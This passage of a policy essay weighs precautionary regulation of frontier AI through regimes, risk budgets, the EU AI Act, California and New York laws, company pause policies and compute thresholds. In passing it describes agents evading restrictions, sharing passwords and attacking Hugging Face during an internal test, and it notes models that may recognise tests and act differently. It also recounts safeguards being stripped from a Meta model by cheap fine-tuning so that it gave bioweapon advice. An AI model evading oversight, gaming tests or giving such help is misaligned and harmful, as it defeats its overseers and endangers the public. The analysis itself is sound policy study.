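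Under a weak regime modelled on the Rio Declaration, the company has to report the finding. The regulator must show reasonable grounds for concern before restricting Heron, and two bad runs are enough. It can then order cost-effective measures, such as a separate login for each agent, a three-month trial at ten hospitals, and a shutdown control that staff can use. The regulator can't block Heron just because the company hasn't proved it safe. If the trial ends without another breach, Heron goes to every hospital that wants it.

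Under a strong regime modelled on the Wingspread statement, with a standard of proof added, the company must submit a safety case before it trains Heron and update the safety case before release. The regulator requires 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 runs involve a breach. Two breaches in 200 runs are far above that limit, so the regulator refuses the licence. The company changes the training and tests the new version until it completes about 3,000 runs in a row without a breach, as the standard requires. Heron reaches hospitals nine months late.

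If the password sharing would have been harmless, the strong regime has delayed better service by nine months at every hospital, and the weak regime has delayed it by three months at most of them. If it would have been dangerous, the weak regime limits the damage to ten hospitals, provided that the fault appears within three months even at that small scale. The strong regime prevents the damage altogether, provided that Heron behaves in hospitals as it did in tests. If Heron can recognise a test, the 3,000 clean runs are much weaker evidence of this than they seem.

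Both regimes could also fail to cover harm that occurs before release. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, which involved no customers and no release. The weak regime covers such a test only if its duties begin with development. The strong regime requires a review of the plan before training, but that helps only if the plan includes the company's own tests.

### Regulating AI as a technology

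*Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, by Arbel, Tokson and Lin, is mainly about whether to regulate the development of AI. They want the law to cover a system's design, training and testing as well as its use, and to require approval before a company develops a new system or applies one in a new context. They call it "myopic" to regulate only particular uses of AI, such as credit decisions and job applications, as an IBM representative had urged the US Congress to do.

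Those who favor regulating AI technology itself, and not only particular uses of it, give four reasons. Some risks come with the technology wherever people use it, because highly capable systems are hard to understand and predict. A single approval process is more efficient than a separate law for every harm. Developers can't ensure that people use a general-purpose system as intended. Rules for known uses will miss harms that nobody has foreseen.

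The third reason has the clearest evidence. Researchers at MIT asked a language model from Meta for help obtaining the 1918 influenza virus in order to release it, and the model refused. They then removed its safeguards with about $200 of further training, and it gave step-by-step advice. Meta had spent an estimated $5 million training the model. A law against bioterrorism already covers a criminal who uses such a model, but it can't restore the safeguards.

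Arbel and colleagues also describe a mistake at OpenAI that reversed the sign of a training reward. The model learned to produce the text that people had rated worst, and the researchers, who were asleep, noticed only when training had finished. Nobody was hurt, but a rule that covered only how AI is used would not apply to such an accident. Arbel and colleagues argue that lawsuits after the event are a poor substitute for oversight because victims often can't trace a harm to its source and penalties may be too small to deter anyone.

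*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that relying too much on rules for AI users would spread the cost of compliance across companies throughout the economy. A rule for developers affects far fewer companies, and those companies know much more about the models.

These arguments support some oversight of development, but not prior approval for every new system or context. The claim that risks are inherent in AI is weaker for discrimination, one of the examples given to support it. A biased hiring model harms applicants only when an employer uses it, and a rule for employers can address that use. Requiring approval for each new context would also bring back much of the burden of regulating uses. The case for regulating the technology itself is strongest where a later rule could not prevent the harm, as with published weights or dangerous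 experiments inside a laboratory.

Arbel and colleagues say they don't want to ban AI research and development, but they would consider prohibiting particular practices, such as building systems that improve themselves, rewrite their own code, act with great autonomy or control many physical tools. Such categories quickly become outdated. Companies now sell agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision, so a ban on highly autonomous systems would remove existing products from the market. A prohibition needs a narrower definition, such as a system that trains its successor without human review.

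Arbel and colleagues justify regulation by maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case. They answer the objection that maximin would sacrifice AI's benefits by arguing that regulation need not be a ban, and that governments could relax the rules if they needed AI to stop an asteroid or a pandemic. However, maximin selects a ban whenever a ban has the least bad worst case. Arbel and colleagues avoid this result by asking whether each additional rule is worth having, which requires weighing costs and benefits instead of only comparing worst cases.

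### Acting without exact probabilities

Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, argues that governments can weigh a risk they can't measure precisely, which some critics of regulation deny. He imagines government scientists reporting that a new technology could cause enormous harm. Most researchers in the field agree, but they can't calculate the risk precisely. Few people would tell the government to do nothing until they can. Tokson points out that governments already act on rough estimates for climate change and pandemics, though he accepts that AI is more uncertain than either.

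Tokson also thinks that people can estimate the risk of extinction by multiplying the probabilities of the steps that would lead to it. Forecasters can judge whether AI will surpass humans in general by looking at the many narrow tasks where it already has. They can estimate the chance that its goals will conflict with ours from examples of AI systems, companies and employees that pursued the wrong goals. To judge what would happen next, he suggests looking at other species, which have died out at 100 to 1,000 times the historical rate since humans came to dominate the planet.

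The last comparison is weak because it shows that a dominant species can wipe out others, but not how likely an AI system is to do so. Multiplying estimates doesn't settle disagreements about them either, and in the earlier three-step example it turned those disagreements into a 125-fold difference. Tokson also overstates expert agreement when he says that a majority put the chance of extinction or its equivalent at 10% or more. In the 2023 survey, only one of the four versions of the question had a median that high.

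Suppose an AI catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. A testing rule that costs $1 billion and removes a tenth of the risk is worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe is above 0.1%. A ban that costs $1 trillion and removes nine tenths of the risk is worthwhile only if the chance is above about 11%. Someone who thinks the chance is 1% and someone who thinks it is 20% should both support the testing rule, but they will disagree about the ban. Uncertainty about probabilities is therefore a better objection to strict measures than to mild ones.

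### One release or a hundred

Even a regulator with accurate probabilities could permit a catastrophe by judging each release separately. Suppose that it blocks any release with more than a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. Developers propose 100 releases, each with an independent chance of 0.1%. The regulator allows them all, but the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe exceeds 1% by the eleventh release and reaches about 9.5% (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰) by the hundredth.

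The calculation assumes that the risks are independent. If all 100 models shared one hidden flaw that would cause a catastrophe either at the first release or never, the total risk would stay at 0.1%. A new model might also reduce the total risk by replacing a more dangerous one. But later models are usually more capable, so the risk per release could also rise.

*Time for caution* (Thoma 2022) argues that precautionary principles face a general problem because the risks they address typically accumulate. A principle applied to each choice separately won't prevent the total risk from growing. It has to constrain a series of choices over time, and the usual wordings don't specify how.

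Such a constraint creates new opportunities for delay. Because the thresholds for harm and likelihood are vague, no single additional release seems to go too far. Thoma adds that people tend to ignore *bygone* risks, which they have already taken and survived. In the example, after 90 safe releases, the last ten carry a combined risk of just under 1%. A regulator who considers only future risks would approve them all, even though the risk of the full series was far over the limit.

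A regulator can reasonably ignore a past risk once the danger is over, as when a nuclear test has failed to ignite the atmosphere. But it should keep counting risks that remain. A model with published weights can still cause harm years later, and so can existing dependence on AI.

Vredenburgh points out that the principle might not even permit a ban if officials judge AI systems one at a time, because each system may bring large benefits. She expects politicians to take this narrow view, given their short-term thinking about climate change. She also considers waiting for an accident that changes their minds. A regulator who deliberately allowed one for that purpose would be using its victims merely as a means, and the accident would have to be bad enough to bring about a ban without being a catastrophe itself.

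The *marginal risk* test, a common way of judging releases, makes the problem worse. A regulator or company using it considers how much danger a model adds to what is already available. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends the test for models with published weights, and it is reasonable for a single release, since blocking a model achieves little if equivalent ones are free. However, each release raises the baseline for the next. If every model is 10% riskier than the one before, each increase looks minor, but the 26th release is more than ten times as risky as the first. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls such comparisons between successive open releases "a slippery slope". A regulator can avoid this by comparing every model with the same fixed reference, such as what people could do without AI.

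### Limiting the total risk

The most direct solution is a limit on total risk, often called a risk budget. To keep the combined risk of 100 releases below 1%, a regulator could allow each one about 0.01%, a tenth of the risk in the example. It could also let developers use the budget at different rates, so a very valuable model could take a larger share. It would then have to divide the budget between companies, or they would rush to release models before their rivals used it up. *CENTRY* (2026) proposes a budget for the components of a single AI system, but the basic idea isn't limited to one system.

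It is difficult to measure how much of the budget each release uses. Even if 100 releases pass without a catastrophe, the risk of each could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. We couldn't tell from that record whether the releases were safe or very lucky, let alone whether the risk of each was 0.1% or 0.01%. Analysts usually start from how often similar harm occurs without AI, but *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) notes that loss of control has no such baseline. *CENTRY* adds that a model's risk can change with its data, computing resources and conditions of use, so a release might use more of the budget long after its approval.

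A regulator can cap things it can count, such as how many hospitals rely on one model or how many agents a company runs at once. These caps limit exposure without requiring an estimate of how likely harm is, but they may restrict safe systems and miss dangerous ones.

A cap also has to hold under pressure to raise it. *Precaution, Information and Time Inconsistency on the Value of the Precautionary Principle* studies a decision-maker who may have passed a tipping point without knowing it. Decision-makers who are unlikely to pass it early tend to increase their activity too quickly, and the paper proves that a precautionary limit imposed at the start does better. The early years of AI may resemble this case, though nobody knows where its tipping points are.

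### Reviewing the whole course of development

Regulators could examine the whole AI industry at regular intervals instead of adding up the risks of separate releases. The OECD's *The PP and innovation* illustrates the danger of doing this only once by imagining a modern regulator deciding whether to allow the first steam engine. With today's knowledge of global warming, the regulator might well have refused, and industrialisation and the improvements in living standards it brought would have been lost. The OECD recommends small trials, gradual expansion and periodic reviews instead of a single decision to allow or forbid.

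Regulators could base such reviews on the *stress tests* that central banks use to find out how banks would cope with a sudden shock. Vredenburgh suggests developing similar methods for AI. For example, a regulator could check how many hospitals could keep working if the most widely used AI model failed for a week. It wouldn't need to know how likely such a failure is. The test would give a fairly direct measure of dependence on AI, which reviews of single releases miss.

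*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes an early-warning system for risks that build up across the frontier AI industry. It acknowledges that the body running the system could burden small developers, come under the influence of large companies, or give the state too much power over information. Its remedies include lighter duties for smaller developers, waiting periods before officials take industry jobs, and an expiry date for the body's powers.

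Stress tests are much less useful for assessing the danger that a system escapes human control. A hospital can practise working without its AI for a day, but no exercise can show how a more capable future system would behave if it resisted correction. Reviewers therefore have to rely on indirect signs, such as how often agents evade restrictions and whether monitoring catches them. They also need the power to delay the next generation of models when those signs worsen, even if no single release has crossed a limit.

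## How far law and company policy are already precautionary

In late 2026, most of what governments require of frontier AI developers is disclosure, testing and incident reports, which are among the milder precautionary measures. Pauses appear mainly in company policies, and licences and prohibitions mainly in bills and campaigners' demands. The law professors Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue that international law already obliges governments to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction.

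### The case for an international duty

The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, is the closest thing to a treaty on the subject. It requires each party to assess whether it needs a moratorium or ban on certain uses of AI, but only uses that the party itself considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The convention doesn't mention extinction, so Druzin and colleagues base the duty they argue for on older law.

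They start from the claim that precaution has become a general principle of international law, which binds states even where no treaty mentions it. States have written it into treaties on climate change, the sea, biodiversity and toxic chemicals. A World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement lets governments adopt provisional food-safety rules when the evidence is insufficient. The seabed chamber that asked for "plausible indications of potential risks" in 2011 also saw a trend towards making precaution part of customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states generally.

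Two WTO rulings count against this claim. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against a European ban on beef from cattle treated with hormones, and observed that the principle, at least outside environmental law, "still awaits authoritative formulation". In 2006 a WTO panel ruled against European delays in approving genetically modified crops. It found that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a principle of general or customary law, and it left the question open.

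In the more recent seabed opinion, the chamber described only a trend towards a rule, and it was discussing mining. Druzin and colleagues apply the principle to AI by arguing that the Rio Declaration puts human beings at the centre of its concerns, so its principles should protect people from other dangers too. That is a fair reading of the declaration's purpose, but most treaties aim to benefit people in some way, so the argument would extend precaution to almost everything.

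Even a recognised principle might only permit states to act, not require them to. Druzin and colleagues therefore connect it to *due diligence*, a state's duty to take reasonable care that activities under its control don't cause serious damage. The seabed chamber held that precaution is part of this duty and that a state breaches the duty if it disregards plausible indications of risk. In May 2024 the full International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea made the same connection for greenhouse gases that pollute the ocean. The European Court of Human Rights cited the principle in 2009 in *Tătar v. Romania*, finding that Romania had failed to assess the risks of a gold mine that used cyanide.

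Due diligence is a duty to make an effort, not to guarantee a result. A government could meet the duty without banning anything if it commissioned a serious study of extinction risk and acted on its main findings, but probably not if it refused to look into the matter.

The duty also doesn't make developers prove that their systems are safe. In *Pulp Mills* (2010), Argentina complained to the International Court of Justice about a mill that Uruguay had allowed on the river between them. Argentina argued that the precautionary approach required Uruguay to prove the mill would not do significant damage. The court replied that the approach might help it interpret the two countries' treaty, but did not shift the burden of proof to Uruguay. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that shifting the burden doesn't have enough international support. A country that sued another over its AI companies would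 therefore probably have to prove its own case, although the companies would hold most of the evidence.

### The right to life

The last part of their argument relies on human rights law, which has an advantage over the general principle in that courts and committees already exist to hear complaints. The right to life binds states, not companies, but states must protect people from companies as well as from their own officials. In a 2019 commentary, the UN Human Rights Committee interpreted this duty as covering "reasonably foreseeable threats", even if no one dies. It also endorsed the precautionary approach for environmental dangers.

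The European Court of Human Rights has applied a similar duty to dangerous activities, such as operating a waste tip or a reservoir close to people's homes. It held that states must regulate their licensing, operation, security and supervision. Druzin and colleagues think the same duty should apply to AI, which would amount to something like a licensing system. However, courts usually leave states some freedom to choose their methods.

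Other rulings set a stricter test. In *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), a case about a police failure to prevent a killing, the European court asked whether the authorities knew or should have known of a "real and immediate risk" to a particular person's life. A risk of extinction at some unknown date would fail that test. Druzin and colleagues answer with a 2022 case in which Torres Strait Islanders complained about Australia's response to climate change. The UN committee considered threats 10 to 15 years away, so complainants can raise a distant threat. But it found no violation of the right to life, although it found that Australia had violated other rights.

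The waste tip is also an imperfect comparison, because engineers knew how the gas inside it could explode, and no one has comparable knowledge of how AI might cause extinction. Since the attack on Hugging Face, it is much easier to argue that a loss of control over AI agents is reasonably foreseeable. A complaint about inadequate supervision of such tests would therefore be stronger than one about extinction.

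International law supports a permission to take precautions much more clearly than a duty to take them. WTO judges accepted in 1998, and again in a 2001 case about asbestos, that a government may act in good faith on a minority scientific opinion from qualified and respected sources. The EU's highest court allows restrictions when studies are inconclusive. These rulings would support a country that kept a dangerous AI model off its market, though it would still have to comply with the other terms of its trade treaties.

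### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act became law in August 2024 and has special rules for general-purpose models with *systemic risk*. The Act defines this as a risk specific to the most capable models that has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of a model's reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", which means from one model to the many products built on it. This closely matches the argument's claim that AI increases the scale of harm. "Reasonably foreseeable" is a knowledge condition in Manson's sense, since it doesn't require proof that harm will occur but seems to exclude dangers that are merely imaginable.

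The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training used more than 10²⁵ *floating-point operations*, the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that the model will reach it. The developer can argue that the model is an exception but must supply the evidence. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold because of its abilities, its number of users or similar features.

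Since 2 August 2025, developers of these models have had to test them, including by simulating attacks, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. They also have to report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. They don't have to get approval before release or prove that the risk is below a fixed limit. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can require a developer to reduce a risk if an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern". It can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model where necessary, but it has to justify doing so.

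It is less clear how far the Act covers harm before release. It excludes research and testing on models that are not yet on the market, although the EU's voluntary code of practice says developers should assess risks during development. An internal test like the one that led to the attack on Hugging Face might fall outside the binding rules.

Another part of the Act covers *high-risk systems*, such as AI used in hiring, education or power supply. It is more precautionary because the provider must show that a system meets the Act's requirements before selling it, though the provider often does this assessment itself. People must also be able to stop the system safely. The amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for most listed uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

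The amendment left the duties for the largest models in place but delayed the requirement for evidence before sale in the sectors where many institutions may come to depend on the same AI.

### California and New York

California's legislature passed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. Before training a very large model, a developer would have had to write a safety plan and make sure it could shut the model down completely. Developers would also have had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure, so the drafters saw that a precaution could do harm once people depended on a system. A developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from certain causes.

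Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that a model's size and cost are poor guides to its danger, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not account for whether a model would be used in a high-risk setting. Exactly a year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which still relies on training compute.

| Law | Status | Main trigger | What the developer must do | Strongest remedy |
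|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, largest models | Duties since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | Over 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the Commission | Assess and reduce systemic risks | Withdrawal or recall of the model |
| California's SB 1047 | Vetoed in September 2024 | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | No release if the risk is unreasonable |
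| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Over 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for companies with revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027 | As in SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |

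SB 53 requires a large developer to explain how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe and what it will do about the danger. The state can fine a company that breaks its own rules, but the company decides how strict those rules are, so the law is much weaker than a licensing system. It covers some risks before a model is released, because large developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. From January 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, which is a modest version of the review that the European Commission asks for in precautionary measures.

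In New York, as in California, legislators voted to prohibit dangerous releases and the governor kept the prohibition from becoming law. The RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025, prohibited developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after agreeing on amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the act close to SB 53. New York still requires faster reporting. Developers there must report a safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

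A federal executive order of October 2023 required developers to report very large training runs and safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. In December 2025 he issued an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. This puts pressure on the states, but an executive order can't repeal or replace their laws.

### What companies have promised to do

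The companies' own policies are in some ways more precautionary than the law. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes them as frameworks in which developers specify in advance which capabilities would pose intolerable risks without sufficient safeguards. One such capability is helping people with basic technical training make and use biological or chemical weapons. Munthe also recommends setting limits before work begins, to avoid his "black hole", but under these policies the companies choose the limits and decide whether they have reached them.

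Two companies have applied stricter safeguards before confirming a danger. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra protection against theft and against misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company had not established that the model had crossed the relevant threshold, but could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. In July 2025 OpenAI did much the same with ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on a computer. It treated the agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry while saying it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

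In both cases the company treated uncertainty as a reason to act and put the burden of proof on the claim that the system was safe. But the remedy was mild, and both systems still went on sale. Extra filters and monitoring cost far less than cancelling a product, so these decisions don't show what a company would do if precaution required it to give up a release.

Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI Flags Possible Critical Cybersecurity Risk in Upcoming Model, Tightens Controls* (2026) reports that on 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out "critical" cybersecurity capabilities in its forthcoming model, Astra. A model reaches that level if it can, without human help, find and exploit severe, previously unknown software flaws or carry out complex attacks on highly secure targets. OpenAI paused some internal development, and *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) adds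 that the company slowed work on the model.

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described the evidence about Astra as preliminary and set out plans for tighter security, more monitoring of models' reasoning and more alignment research. The new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* said that, after further tests, the company believed Astra met the critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI then released Astra with stronger safeguards.

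The company had therefore acted 25 days before it reached a firm conclusion. The early warning about Astra's abilities was correct, though one case can't show how often such warnings will be right. The case shows that a developer can pause some work on incomplete evidence and resume it within weeks, which is relevant to the worry that every pause will become permanent. But this pause was partial, and OpenAI decided for itself when to end it.

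### When the companies would pause

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework went further than the laws in the table. At the critical level, it required safeguards during development as well as before release, and it required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified adequate ones. It also let OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI publicly disclosed the change and did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Constantin reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026.

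Anthropic's original policy of 2023 committed the company to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. Version 3, published in February 2026, replaced this with a much narrower commitment to delay development if Anthropic is leading AI development and considers the risk of catastrophe significant. The company argued that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful ones would determine how fast the technology advanced. That is a reasonable concern about a pause by one company, but the new commitment is weakest when competition is closest, which may be when a company is most tempted to neglect safety.

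Anthropic has since applied another threshold in its policy before reaching it in practice. The threshold is met when AI's contribution to research doubles the speed at which AI capabilities improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Anthropic told American financial regulators it had determined that it met this threshold. It based the decision on "what we expect from future models", not on observations of current ones. A document dated the day before stated that Anthropic did not think its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

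A forecast is about as precautionary as a trigger can be, but outsiders can't easily check it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. Much of it had several plausible interpretations, so without seeing it, readers can't judge whether they would have reached the same conclusions.

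Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes, as a partial solution, that evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company with access similar to that of its own risk teams. They would verify safety practices and report incidents. This would improve the evidence but would not give anyone outside the company the power to stop a project.

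### Why training compute is a poor trigger

The laws in the table all use training compute because a developer can estimate it before training starts. For a typical language model, the number of training operations is about 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of parameters (adjustable values) the model uses to process each token (a short piece of text) and *D* is the number of tokens in its training data. A model that uses a trillion parameters per token and trains on 17 trillion tokens therefore needs about 10²⁶ operations (6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³).

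Training compute measures the effort put into a model rather than its ability. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10²⁶ operations, according to statements by its co-founder Sam McCandlish reported by the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*. He attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and said that AI's growing role in research could speed it up further.

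SB 53 counts the compute used for later rounds of training as well as the first, but this doesn't solve the problem because, as backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform*, Anthropic's figure already includes later training. backslashN also worries about proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, since dangerous models might soon need so little compute that developers could train them on smaller, unmonitored clusters. A reply to the post cautions that Anthropic's statement covers only "most" of its models, so the most powerful ones may still be above the law's threshold.

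Training compute also doesn't measure how much computation a model uses after training. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned in January 2025 that frontier AI laws were based on the assumption that developers would keep improving models by making their initial training larger. Companies were already turning to "reasoning", in which a model does more computation while it works on an answer. A model's training total stays the same however long it works on an answer and however many copies a company runs. Yet by working together, the agents that attacked Hugging Face did what none of them could have done alone.

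McCandlish goes further and says that relying on the 10²⁶ threshold left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. He works for a competitor and acknowledges that Anthropic doesn't have other developers' training data, so this is weaker evidence than his figures for Claude. A lower threshold that covered the model might still have excluded the incident, because SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. Deception that undermines a developer's controls can also count, but only if it shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

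Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended lowering the American threshold to 10²⁵ operations, which the EU already uses. How long that would help depends on how fast algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, a tenfold reduction in the threshold offsets about 2.1 years of progress (ln 10 ÷ ln 3); if it falls to a sixth, the figure is about 1.3 years. A lower threshold also covers more models that pose little danger. *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., October 2026) quoted the investor David Sacks, who objected that a draft bill in Congress with a 10²⁵ trigger would eventually cover small start-ups.

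One alternative is to measure how well a model has learned. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on *pretraining loss*, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training (lower is better). Under this kind of conditional pause, each company would promise not to pass a given limit until it had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring its models.

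Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the proposal in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and published the company's own loss figures, but thinks loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after its first stage of training. Unlike training compute, loss also reflects better algorithms. However, it doesn't depend on the later stage, *reinforcement learning*, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in what they can do.

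Regulators would probably do best to use compute or spending to decide which developers must run tests, and to base stricter measures on the results. The EU's power to designate models below its compute threshold is also useful. Neither approach solves the problem of models that behave differently in tests, but both can get models tested that otherwise might not be.

### Calls to slow down or stop

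The attack on Hugging Face made the pace of AI development a diplomatic issue. On 21 September 2026, as world leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly, a UN-backed scientific panel warned that current safeguards were "unravelling". The same day, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway jointly declared that humans must keep control of AI. Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" the next day. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face then briefed the Security Council and asked for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents.

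Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, recounts these events in *Statement* (2026) and wants governments to go much further. He proposes licences that would require companies to "guarantee", before development and again before release, that their systems are controllable and safe. He also wants criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm, and a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, in particular *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. Read literally, the licence requirement is a super-strong version of the precautionary principle, because no developer can guarantee safety. The halt is narrower, and a regulator could define it more precisely.

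Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, argues that governments should prohibit superintelligence now instead of waiting for "another warning shot". Like the prohibition in the previous list of measures, this one would take effect before the dangerous system exists, but it differs on the burden of proof, because governments wouldn't first have to show that every milder measure would fail.

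The companies now ask for slower development, though not for a prohibition. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for coordination on the pace of frontier AI development. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* supports joint action by developers, along with government measures that change developers' incentives and help monitor them. It argues that policy should develop in steps, with basic safeguards now and stronger rules as capabilities grow. Its detailed proposals concern cybersecurity, and it leaves detailed proposals on pacing until later.

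A Californian bill introduced on 8 December 2026 is more specific. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), it would apply from April 2027 to companies that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past year and have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ operations. The bill would cap the share of computing power these companies may devote to frontier research and make them wait for a set period after finishing a model before using it to automate that research. During the wait, they could still test the model and sell access to it.

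SB 27 therefore limits the speed of AI development as a whole, without requiring anyone to show that a particular model is dangerous. This avoids having to judge each release separately, but it would also slow research that turned out to be safe. Lifland and colleagues, who support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors, expect that it could meaningfully slow AI development, which is the result they want.

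### Washington and Beijing

The American government has resisted binding limits. At the UN in September, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. In November he said he didn't mind guardrails as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, but two weeks later he told foreign leaders his government opposed "any form of robust regulation". That position leaves room for voluntary precautions and perhaps for narrow rules, but not for a licence that a regulator could refuse.

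Since August 2023, China has required companies to complete a security assessment before they offer the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The rules put the burden on the provider before release, but they mainly regulate the content a service produces, so they are a poor model for preventing a loss of control. At an international summit on AI safety later that year, China's representative called AI technologies "uncertain, unexplainable". In November 2026 the country's economic planning agency said it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering a system's whole life cycle.

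The two presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen the same month. China's account of the meeting said that the countries should keep AI "always under human control". Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but did not say what would trigger them or who would check that both sides complied.

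## Whether precaution blocks beneficial development

The main argument for keeping AI rules light is that strict ones would prevent more good than harm. Critics of precaution often combine four claims, which need different kinds of evidence:

- Precaution gives up benefits that are surer than the harms it prevents.
- It protects established companies, because they can afford to comply and newcomers can't.
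- It moves development to places that take less care.
- It stops the trial and error by which people learn to make a technology safe.

These claims are separate from the objection that precaution forbids every option, because they could all be true of a principle with clear instructions.

### Benefits that never arrive

The law professor John McGinnis argued in his 2010 essay *Accelerating AI* that the American government should support research into safe AI instead of banning or heavily regulating the technology. He thought a ban would be hard to enforce because AI has great military value and rival countries could ignore it. He also expected AI to help people foresee and manage the dangers of other fast-moving technologies, so a country that stopped developing AI would lose that help.

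Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin give a much longer list of drawbacks in *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. They object to 11 policies, including bans on delivery robots, permits for self-driving lorries, and a right to have a person review an AI system's decision.

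One of Castro and McLaughlin's examples is Deep Patient, a system that researchers at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York trained on the records of 700,000 patients. It predicts diseases such as schizophrenia, which doctors find hard to foresee, but its developers struggle to explain particular predictions. A rule that all medical AI must be explainable could keep Deep Patient out of hospitals, even though doctors can check its accuracy against what later happens to patients. Castro and McLaughlin conclude that "speculative concerns should not hold back concrete benefits".

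The benefits lost by restricting a technology are easy to overlook. According to Ethics Unwrapped, Sunstein suspects that supporters of precaution hate losses more than they enjoy gains, so they notice a technology's harms and play down its benefits. For example, nobody can identify the people whom safer self-driving cars would have saved, but the families of people killed by self-driving cars know what happened.

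Rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, is an example of what AI might offer patients. Insilico Medicine used AI to find the protein that the drug blocks and to design the drug. According to AJMC, the company identified the drug candidate in 18 months and completed the first human tests within 30 months of starting the search. In the next trial, 54 patients took the drug and 17 took a placebo. Insilico Medicine (2026) reports that patients who took 60 mg once a day could breathe out an average of 98.4 millilitres more air after 12 weeks.

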